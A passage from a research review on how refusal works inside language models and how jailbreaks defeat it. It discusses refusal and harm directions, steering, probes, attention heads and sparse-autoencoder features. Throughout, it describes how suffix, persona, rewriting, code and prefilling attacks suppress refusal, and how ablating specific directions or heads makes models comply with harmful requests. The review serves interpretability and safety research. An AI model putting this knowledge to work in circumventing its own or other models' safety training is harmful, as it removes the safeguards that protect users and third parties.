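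Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to give an early account of how one kind of jailbreak works. They took an optimised suffix that made Qwen 1.8B comply and added it to 128 harmful instructions. The activations at the last token then aligned with the refusal direction only about as much as they did for harmless instructions. Random suffixes of the same length had little effect, so extra text alone was not the cause. The analysis covered one suffix on one small model, and it did not establish what the suffix had suppressed. The model normally refused every harmful instruction used to compute r, so r could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture.

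### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal using harmful instructions that the model mistakenly accepted without any jailbreak and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the response. They examined the second position because chat models refuse far less often when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

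At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

The grouping does not show what the later position represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a post about the work with the same title as the paper, acknowledges that the later activations might still represent harmfulness, but wrongly. The model would then accept a harmful instruction because, by that point, it had misjudged the instruction as harmless. Steering alone cannot rule this out, because adding either direction to harmless instructions makes the model refuse them.

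Zhao and colleagues separate the two with a reply-inversion test, in which the refusal word means "harmless". After each request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A direction that makes a request seem more harmful should push the model towards "Certainly", while one that promotes refusal words should push it towards "No".

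| Request | Answer without steering | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmless row shows that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal words. It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and would have stayed "No" if the intervention had no effect. The harmful row is better evidence, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", the opposite of what a stronger harm signal should do.

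In the comments on that post, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. An author replied that the direction may elicit refusal tokens directly, and that the meaning of those tokens depends on the context. This makes the refusal direction look much like an output-level control. If we ignore a final rescaling step, the logit of token i is uᵢ · x, the dot product of a fixed vector for that token and the last activation. Adding αr, a multiple of the refusal direction, at the last layer changes each logit by α(uᵢ · r), which is a logit bias of a different size for each token. Adding it at an earlier layer only partly resembles a logit bias, because the remaining layers can use the change in other ways.

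In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions is only about 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones, so moving an activation along one of these directions hardly moves it along the other. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal nearly intact.

Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this in jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal fell overall, while the harm signal stayed strong for some prompts but not others. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 recognised 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behaviour changed but the harm signal stayed largely the same.

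### Evidence that jailbreaks also weaken the harm signal

An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), suggests the opposite. It examined 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models, using a harmfulness direction computed from harmful questions paired with harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. In most of the models, requests with a successful jailbreak had much lower values along this direction at the end of the instruction than the same requests without one. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

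Part of the disagreement may come from where they measured. Ball and colleagues read the direction at the marker that ends the instruction, one of the template tokens where Arditi and colleagues had found refusal. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations there reflect refusal more than harmfulness, so Ball and colleagues may have mostly measured a drop in the refusal signal. They knew about this problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B but led to similar conclusions, so token position probably does not explain the whole effect.

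Jailbreaks that reduced the signal more did not consistently succeed more often. Two of the largest reductions came from jailbreaks that mixed the harmful request with unrelated writing tasks, and one of these succeeded on only 32.7% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A persona jailbreak reduced the signal less on Qwen 14B but succeeded on 96.9% of requests. The measurements also covered only successful attempts, and linking the reduction to success would require comparing these with failed attempts using the same jailbreak.

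In steering experiments, Ball and colleagues found causal evidence that jailbreaks share some internal component. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it made to the activations to get a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted these vectors while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. On average, between 0% and 14% still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. Vectors from one type also reduced the success of very different types, including unreadable suffixes. When they added the vectors while the models processed plain harmful requests, 27% to 93% of the requests succeeded, compared with 0% to 19% for random vectors.

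Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes (small classifiers) to predict each attempt's success from the model's activation at the last prompt token. On new attempts using attacks seen in training, accuracy was at least 70% for all five models and above 80% for three. When they tested on an attack left out of the training data, mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except for a Mistral model with no explicit safety training.

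Kirch and colleagues interpret the probes' poor transfer to new attacks as a sign that different attacks exploit different features. But a probe could also do well on familiar attacks by recognising which attack was used. If 90% of the examples from one attack are successes and 90% of those from another are failures, a probe that identifies the attack will be right 90% of the time without detecting anything about refusal. It would have no basis for predicting whether a new attack succeeds, and its accuracy could fall below chance if the new attack resembled a familiar one that usually had the opposite outcome. Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset, as Kirch and colleagues did, does not prevent this.

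Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Steering with non-linear probes, which can learn curved boundaries, changed compliance more than steering with linear probes did, while the models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed roughly the same. This suggests that a single linear direction misses part of what affects compliance. But the linear method shifted every activation by the same vector, whereas the non-linear method adjusted each activation separately over several steps, and some of its advantage may come from this flexibility. Kirch and colleagues also note that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

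The two studies can be reconciled because blocking a jailbreak and predicting its success are different tasks. Attacks may disturb the network in different ways but all eventually weaken refusal. If so, each jailbreak vector would partly point away from refusal, and subtracting any of them would strengthen refusal against every attack. A probe trained on the early disturbances from some attacks could still fail on another.

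### Three attacks that suppress different signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both of Zhao and colleagues' directions to compare three types of attack: a persona prompt, one that rewrites the request in more innocent terms, and one that hides it in computer code. Plain harmful requests activate both directions, and harmless ones activate neither. The table describes successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at one late layer.

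| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting | Below that of harmless requests | Present | Both strong |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weak, but distinct from harmless responses |

These results are consistent with both earlier findings. The persona attack fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which refusal fails although the harm signal remains. The other two attacks fit Ball and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks can make the model represent a request as less harmful. For the rewriting attack, a weak harm signal may not be an error, because if the new wording reads like an ordinary educational question, the model may have represented the prompt accurately but not the purpose behind it.

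Chua and colleagues write in one summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but on Llama the rewriting attack activated this direction and still succeeded. Activating the refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. The signal along this direction may have been too weak, or other parts of the activation may have favoured compliance more strongly.

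The separation was less clear on Qwen-2.5-7B. There, persona and rewriting prompts both had moderate to high values on both directions, while code prompts again overlapped with harmless ones. Even on Llama, the two prompt directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated only in late layers. Across five model families, Llama and Gemma had the cleanest separation at the prompt, while Mistral and Qwen had more entangled directions. The three patterns show what can happen, but an attack may not produce the same pattern on every model.

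Chua and colleagues computed two further directions from the first 32 response tokens to test whether the model recognises harm once it has begun to answer. The harm direction is the average activation during harmful answers minus the average during harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the average during refusals minus the average during harmful answers. The harm and refusal signals were both strong during responses to the persona and rewriting attacks, even where one had been missing from the prompt. They returned only partly under the code attack, and on Llama the refusal signal was negative in late layers.

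Chua and colleagues conclude that recognition of harm comes too late to redirect a response that has already started to comply. This fits the prefilling experiments, in which models often continued a harmful opening. However, they plotted each type of attack at the response token where its signal peaked, which shows how strong the signal became but not whether it came too late to change the response.

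The harm signal may also return simply because the model is processing the harmful text it has just written. A model might represent such text as harmful whoever wrote it. One could test this by running the base model on the same responses. If its harm signal rose as much, the signal's return would reflect how models ordinarily process harmful text rather than a delayed safety check.

Later work supports the idea that recognition and refusal fail separately. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), some jailbreaks weaken both, while others leave recognition stronger and mainly weaken the later computation that produces refusal. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoning models, harmfulness could be read from the activations throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal came mainly at the start of the final answer. This could explain why many of the reasoning models that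 Struppek and colleagues tested wrote harmful reasoning and then refused in the answer.

### More than one refusal direction

All of these measurements treat refusal as one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to find directions that produce refusal when added and remove it when ablated, with little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination of its basis directions with weights of zero or more, so a two-dimensional cone with perpendicular basis directions is a quarter of a plane.

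Perpendicular directions need not be separate mechanisms. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, removing v leaves the activation's component along r unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers compute non-linear functions of the whole activation, so a change along v can alter what they write along r. For example, when Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, the standard direction became weaker in later layers. Ablating the standard direction also weakened the perpendicular one.

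They therefore required that ablating either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Even so, they found several refusal directions, though each new one tended to be less effective. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together produced a higher attack success rate than ablating the standard direction. If all these directions acted through the same mechanism, the extra ablations should have added little.

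It is less certain that models normally use these directions. The search rewarded directions that made the model produce particular refusals and harmful answers about 30 tokens long, so it could have found several internal ways to force those openings. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target texts for every direction may have hidden more distinct mechanisms. They did show that a prompt can affect one of the new directions. Suffixes they optimised to suppress it jailbroke the model 36% of the time, close to the rate from ablating the direction. But because they optimised the suffixes for this purpose, the result does not show that ordinary jailbreaks act on the same direction.

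In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from different categories of non-compliance, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

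Ablation revealed differences that addition had hidden: removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests. Different internal states can therefore lead to much the same output. Kainan and Zychlinski found similar first-token probabilities for harmful requests and requests with missing material, but those probabilities would not reveal that the two kinds of refusal depend on partly different components.

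### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it to produce the output. Base models are the clearest example. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* finds that harmfulness is already readable in their activations, yet the base models that Qi and colleagues tested usually answered harmful requests. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* also finds that training after pretraining strengthens the production of refusal more than the recognition of harm. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which complied while their harm signal stayed largely intact, suggest that later training can also undo the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

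Kwon found that, under a prefilling attack, the harm representation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was more reliable for detecting harmful requests than for restoring refusal. A monitor that read this representation caught every harmful request with no false alarms. When Kwon added the harm direction at the response positions, even the best settings brought refusals of harmful requests back to only 71% to 83%, and they also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests.

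The monitor separated harmful requests from harmless ones cleanly. If the model refused whenever its harm signal passed a threshold, adding a fixed amount to that signal should therefore have restored refusal for harmful requests only. For example, suppose harmful requests had a signal of 3, harmless ones had a signal of 0, and the attack had raised the threshold to 5. Adding 2.5 to every request's signal would push only the harmful ones past the threshold. Kwon tried many layers and strengths but found no setting that did this. The separation the monitor detected may be missing at the response positions, or the added direction may trigger refusal without involving any judgement of the request.

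Interventions can also mislead, because they may change more than their names suggest. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes steering meant only to make a model more compliant or to make it answer in JSON, a structured data format. At layer 30, the compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, and the JSON steering moved 58.2%. Both also suppressed the usual refusal openings. In such a late layer, the boundary may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so the shift could be a loss of harm recognition, a loss of refusal, or both.

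### What the patterns imply for output probabilities

The logits for the first response token are computed from the activation at the last prompt token, so they can show two conflicting tendencies only if both are still present in that activation. The three attacks on Llama should therefore affect these logits differently. This is a prediction from the activations rather than a measurement of the probabilities.

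| Internal pattern | Expected probabilities at the first token | Expected probabilities later |
|---|---|---|
| Harm present, refusal suppressed | Compliance clearly favoured, with the conflict hidden | Refusal tokens may become more likely |
| Harm suppressed, refusal present | Refusal keeps a noticeable share | Refusal tokens may become more likely |
| Both suppressed | Much like a harmless request in the same format | Little sign of refusal |

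Only in the second pattern should the conflict be visible in the first-token logits. In the first, the model still represents the request as harmful, but that information stops affecting the opening before the model computes its output probabilities. Results should also vary between samples in the second pattern. If refusal keeps a probability of 0.3 at the first token, the chance that five independent responses all begin without refusing is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If refusal has a probability of only 0.02, the chance is 90%.

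Prefilling differs from all three attacks because it leaves both signals in the prompt intact, so the conflict is visible in the logits until someone fixes the first token. It resembles them only at the later stage, when the model continues a response that has begun to comply. Evidence from prefilling can therefore help explain why the persona attack keeps working after the harm signal returns, but not how the persona prompt suppressed refusal or how code kept the request from registering as harmful.

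The predictions also depend on how closely the refusal direction tracks the logits, and Park and colleagues found strong agreement only on Llama. Even on Llama, the first-token probabilities may not distinguish the persona attack from the code attack, since both should make refusal unlikely. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion question might distinguish them using only the model's outputs. A model that still represents the harm should tend to answer yes when asked whether the jailbroken request could cause harm. But the added question changes the prompt, and the jailbreak may also distort the answer, so a "No" would be hard to interpret without reading the activations too.

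## Tracing refusal through attention heads and learned features

A refusal direction summarises a whole activation, but many parts of the network contribute to that activation, including several attention heads and an MLP in each layer. Researchers have tried to find which of these parts produce refusal and how jailbreaks affect them. Most of their methods score a part by how much it changes the output probabilities, often using the logits of just two words, so the results are not fully independent of the output-level evidence.

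### From activations to logits

The network turns its final activation h into logits by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W h

The compliance–refusal margin for two tokens is (u_comply − u_refuse) · h, where u is a token's row in the unembedding matrix and h is the activation. It measures how far the activation points along the direction set by the choice of tokens.

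The logit lens estimates which token the model would favour if the computation stopped at an earlier layer. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally converts the final layer's activations into token scores, to that layer's activations. Middle layers may store information in a form that this matrix cannot read, so a variant called the tuned lens, which *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes, first trains a correction for each layer. A clear reading can still mislead, because later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026). So the model may still refuse even if the lens shows no refusal words in a middle layer.

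Direct logit attribution divides the final logits among the parts of the network. The final activation is the sum of everything the heads and MLPs have added to the residual stream, so each addition can be multiplied by W separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this identifies which parts write an answer into the stream, whereas the logit lens only finds the layer where the answer becomes visible.

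Suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. Their rows are refuse = (1, 0), comply = (0, 1) and third = (0, 2). If the final activation is (3, 1), the logits are 3, 1 and 2. The table shows how much two heads and the rest of the network each contribute to these logits.

| Source | Output | "Refuse" logit | "Comply" logit | Third logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
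| Head A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Everything else | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

A researcher who looked only at the margin would call head A a refusal head and head B a compliance head, although head B raises the third token's logit more than the compliance token's. The method also counts only direct contributions, so a head in an early layer that caused head A to write (2, 0) would score zero. Real models also rescale the final activation before unembedding it, so the contributions add up exactly only if one holds the scale fixed.

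### Equal margins from different interventions

The same example shows why two interventions can differ even when they change the margin by the same amount. One adds 2 to the "comply" logit, and the other moves the activation from (3, 1) to (2, 2).

| Case | Logits (refuse, comply, third) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3, 1, 2 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| 2 added to the "comply" logit | 3, 3, 2 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
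| Activation moved to (2, 2) | 2, 2, 4 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |

Both interventions raise the margin from −2 to 0. After the logit change, refusing and complying are equally likely and the third token is the least likely. After the activation change, the third token is by far the most likely. If that token begins a story or a clarifying question, the model will do something that the margin does not measure.

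In this tiny vocabulary, the activation (−1, −1) exactly reproduces the probabilities from the logit change. It gives logits of −1, −1 and −2, each 4 lower than 3, 3 and 2, and lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. A real vocabulary has many times more tokens than an activation has numbers, so in general no change to the activation shifts one token's logit without shifting others. An activation edit shifts the logits of many words at once, and a logit bias on a few chosen words can only partly match it.

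### Replacing and removing parts

Activation patching tests what happens when part of a model behaves differently, which attribution does not do because it is calculated from an ordinary run. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, saves the activations from one run, and inserts some of them into the other. If the output changes, those activations were enough to change it.

*Refusal mechanisms*, an early post about Llama-2-7B-Chat, used 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object to be made. Its score was the compliance–refusal margin for two words, with the sign reversed. When the researchers copied the outputs of six attention heads at one token position from a harmful run into a harmless one, the model gave a wary response to a request for a pie recipe. When they also doubled those outputs, it refused outright. The refusals still mentioned pies, so the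 heads had changed whether the model treated the task as harmful, but not which task it identified.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers removed the six heads or replaced their outputs with those from runs on harmless requests. They report in the comments that the model still strongly refused harmful requests, so the heads were not necessary for refusal, though they were sufficient to cause it.

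Other routes to refusal could explain this, and so could self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a removed one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts have supplied the other 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that removal experiments can therefore underestimate a part's importance. It also says that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, which may be why researchers have found compensating parts only in late layers.

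The results of patching also depend on the output measure, which is usually the change in a probability, a logit difference or the KL divergence between distributions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability and logit difference can assign different importance to the same positions, and that probability can miss parts of the model that work against an answer. This is a particular problem for refusal because aligned models are often nearly certain to refuse. If there are only two possible tokens, one that complies and one that refuses, raising the logit of complying relative to refusing from −8 to −5 raises the probability of complying from 0.0003 to 0.007, while raising it from −1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.88. The logit difference rises by 3 in both cases, but a researcher who scored patches by probability would miss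 the first change.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and relying most on the logit difference where they disagree. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists as one advantage that the logit difference cancels out the effect of parts that promote both tokens equally. However, it does not reveal whether a part promotes a third token, as head B does. KL divergence would register that change, but it does not show whether the model has moved towards complying or towards something else.

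### Whether jailbreaks suppress refusal heads

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) is the broadest comparison of attacks at this level, covering seven jailbreaks on five Llama and Vicuna chat models. The researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then used the unembedding matrix to find the words that best matched each end of the direction the probes had learned. For Llama-2-7B, these were "Sorry" and "Sure". The researchers scored every head and MLP layer by its direct contribution to the difference between those two words' logits.

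Only a few parts scored highly. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to affirmation. The same two heads scored highly in Vicuna-7B, which shares Llama's pretraining but was trained differently afterwards. Pretraining may therefore largely determine which heads are used for refusal after later training.

The measurements in He et al. do not support their conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress the parts of the model that produce refusal and strengthen those that produce affirmation. In the table, a value of 1 is the head's average activity on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and on harmless requests for the affirmation head. All figures are for Llama-2-7B.

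| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | – |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Request rewritten inside another task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 41% |
| Encoded request in a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 37% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Request reworded by another model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 30% |
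| Automatically varied template (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 26% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 24% |
| Automatically evolved role-play (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 23% |

With GCG and PAIR, the refusal head kept 0.9997 of its normal activity. These values are unlikely to both be misprints, since the paper's discussion also reports that GCG caused no decrease. Across all five models, the refusal head kept at least 98% of its activity in 8 of the 35 model-attack combinations. The claim about affirmation is also too strong, because GPTFuzz and AutoDAN barely changed the affirmation head in Llama-2-7B.

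The attacks reach similar success rates with different internal effects. GCG and PAIR promote affirmation while the refusal head works as usual, GPTFuzz mainly weakens refusal, and the three most successful attacks do both. This last pattern does not hold on Vicuna-7B, where the three most successful attacks left the refusal head at more than 98% of its normal activity, as did the least successful one. Two heads are evidently too small a part of the network to explain which attacks work.

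He et al. also used the logit lens on individual prompts. For a nested-fiction prompt, no refusal words appeared in any of the layers they displayed. For a GCG prompt, the five most likely words included both refusal and affirmative words, and the affirmative ones became more likely only in the last few layers. In such a case, refusal should keep a visible share of the first-token probability. A PAIR prompt produced only refusal words up to the final layer. This may still be consistent with the affirmation head's high average on PAIR prompts, because an average can hide prompts that behave differently, and other parts of the network can outweigh one head.

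In every model, prompts that the probe scored as safer also tended to have more active affirmation heads and less active refusal heads, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation was almost inevitable, because the probe's direction determined the two words used to identify these heads, and the heads' outputs feed into the activations the probe reads. Changing the heads during a jailbreak and measuring the effect would provide better evidence.

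### Early heads that jailbreaks suppress

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, intervened on heads chosen by their contribution to the refusal direction in a middle layer. This measure identifies early heads that direct logit attribution would miss. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, they found about 20 heads per model that were active on plain harmful requests but suppressed under successful jailbreaks. More than 60% of these were in the first four layers. Another 17 to 19 heads, mostly in middle layers, became more active under attack.

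To imitate an attack, Yin and colleagues suppressed the first group of heads while the models read plain harmful requests that the models normally refused. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2. Changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. They describe the suppression as sufficient to produce compliance, but do not claim that real attacks work only this way.

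The random heads are a useful control, but the comparison is probably unequal. The edit subtracted refusal-related output from each head, and a head's weights determine how much that subtraction changes the rest of the network. Editing heads that write strongly along the refusal direction would therefore cause a larger change. A better control would adjust the edits to random heads until they moved the activation equally far. This would show whether the choice of heads matters or whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

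Yin and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 14, so these heads are different from the later ones that He and colleagues identified in Llama-2-7B. The findings may still be compatible, because an attack that suppresses early heads changes the activations that later heads receive, and the later heads may then contribute less to refusal. But this cannot explain an attack such as GCG on Llama-2-7B, where He and colleagues found the late refusal head fully active.

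Yin and colleagues' main evidence that jailbreaks bypass the harm signal without erasing it is the heads that became more active under attack. They measure what remains of the signal by the average size of the middle-layer activity. Under attack, this fell by 44% on Llama-2, from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222, and by 28% on Llama-3. Removing the attack-resistant heads reduced what was left by a further 18% on Llama-2 and 14% on Llama-3. Because the measure ignores whether activity points towards refusal or away from it, activity that opposes refusal would count as a surviving safety signal. A separate test on Gemma-2B is more persuasive. A detector that read a broader set of activations scored 0.976 out of 1 on a set of adversarial prompts, while judging the same prompts by whether the model refused scored 0.270.

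*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) ran an experiment close to the test proposed for Jailbreak A in the two-step example. That test was to keep the jailbreak prompt and make the first token a refusal. The paper identified the connections most responsible for a complying first token under a suffix attack, and removed them only while the model produced its first token. The model then began with a refusal and went on to refuse. If the intact model also reprocessed the prompt before continuing, the removal could affect the rest of the response only through the first token, and the suffix's success would have depended on the complying opening it produced.

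### Competing heads under a fixed opening

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, examined attention heads under what is in effect prefilling. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmful instructions with the same complying phrase either inside the user's message or at the start of the response. On Llama-2, the phrase's position made the difference. It never worked inside the message, but at the start of the response it produced success rates from 16% to 58% on three sets of instructions.

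The researchers looked for heads behind this difference with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows particular routes through the network. They scored each head by

D(P_clean ‖ P_jailbreak) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

where P_clean is the output distribution when the phrase is in the message and P_jailbreak is the distribution when it opens the response. They say that a high score means the patch restored normal behaviour. That would be right if they had inserted activations from the clean run into the jailbreak run, but they describe the opposite. Under their description, a head that does nothing leaves P_patched equal to P_clean, so the second term is zero and the useless head gets the highest score of all. Either the description or the interpretation must be wrong.

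Their later experiments do not depend on that score. They switched off each of the top ten heads individually and called it a safety head if attacks then succeeded more often, or a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often. They then removed or amplified several heads at once. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-2 when they changed three heads.

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
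|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 23.0% | 58.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises from a conflict between the drive to continue text and the safety training. Amplifying the continuation heads has a large effect, but removing them has a much smaller one, leaving the attack's success rate at 70% to 83% of its original value. Most of the attack's success therefore does not depend on these three heads, perhaps because many others also help to continue text. Fivefold amplification pushes heads well outside their normal range, and the study includes no comparison with amplifying random heads.

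The scoring adds to the uncertainty because each response was only 32 tokens long and fixed rules decided whether it was harmful. A response that complied for one sentence and then refused could count as a success, as could incoherent text from an over-amplified model. The published examples are coherent, but there are only three.

The same kind of head also had different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues used a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which the model should answer "Yes" if a request is harmful. Removing the safety heads from Llama-2 cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, removing them left the share at 97.1%, while amplifying them fivefold cut it to 44.6%. The Llama heads seem to help recognise harm, and the Qwen heads seem to promote refusal. Any study that measured only how often attacks succeed would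 classify both as safety heads.

### Explaining one jailbreak with learned features

A single attention head can do several unrelated jobs, and so can a single neuron. Sparse autoencoders offer a different way to divide up an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation x into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

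f = φ(Wₑx + bₑ), and then x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here φ is a non-linear function, and training makes x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. Each feature has its own direction in activation space. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the labels are informed guesses.

Kumar and Ahuja use these features to explain individual jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, starts from a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It then takes one feature direction v, of length 1, at one token of the jailbreak prompt, and gives the activation there the value it had for the plain request:

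h′ = h_jailbreak + [v · (h_plain − h_jailbreak)] v

Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. LOCA chooses the token and feature by using gradients to estimate how much each possible change would reduce the KL divergence between the first-token distributions of the plain request and the jailbreak. It makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

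LOCA needed about six changes to bring back the refusal's first token on Llama-3.1-8B, about nine on Gemma-3-27B, ten on Qwen3-8B and twelve on Gemma-2-2B. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. Those methods average over tokens and choose all their changes at once, whereas LOCA takes account of the changes it has already made. LOCA also did better in a check of the full responses for 50 Llama jailbreaks, which matters because a first token can look like a refusal even when the attack has worked.

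In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's instruction. By the middle layers, it shifted towards punctuation and the template tokens after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal. This suggests the network first extracts information from the request and forms the refusal signal later.

In one case study, a role-play prompt led Llama to answer a request about illegal weapons. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature associated with requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had both suppressed a harm-related signal and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. The layer 3 explanation was much less clear. It involved five changes to features typically associated with text about topics such as newsletters and chemical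 companies, and the last change strengthened a feature associated with *harmless* questions.

Such explanations show that a small set of changes is enough to restore refusal, but many other sets might do the same. The Llama autoencoder has more than 125,000 features and the case-study prompt has hundreds of tokens, so there were tens of millions of possible single changes, and LOCA searched for those that would most affect the first token. A converse test would insert the jailbreak's values for the same features into the plain request. If the model then complied, those features would explain much better why the attack had worked.

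To copy values between prompts of different lengths, LOCA has to match their tokens. Matching the instruction tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order, which weakens the token-by-token interpretation. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a harmful request carry a similar safety-related component. If so, LOCA may sometimes restore a general harm signal instead of repairing what the jailbreak did to a particular word.

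Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, searched for features whose removal makes a model comply with a plain harmful request. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found evidence of redundant features that stay inactive until other features are suppressed, which resembles self-repair among attention heads. A list of the features active during an ordinary refusal will therefore omit some that could still produce a refusal.

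### A refusal that waits for the end of a sentence

The studies so far mostly explain the start of a response. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) followed a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, through several points in the model's response. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation built from 30 million learned features. They used this to draw attribution graphs, which trace a chosen output token back through the features that raised or lowered its logit. They tested the graphs by changing features in the original model.

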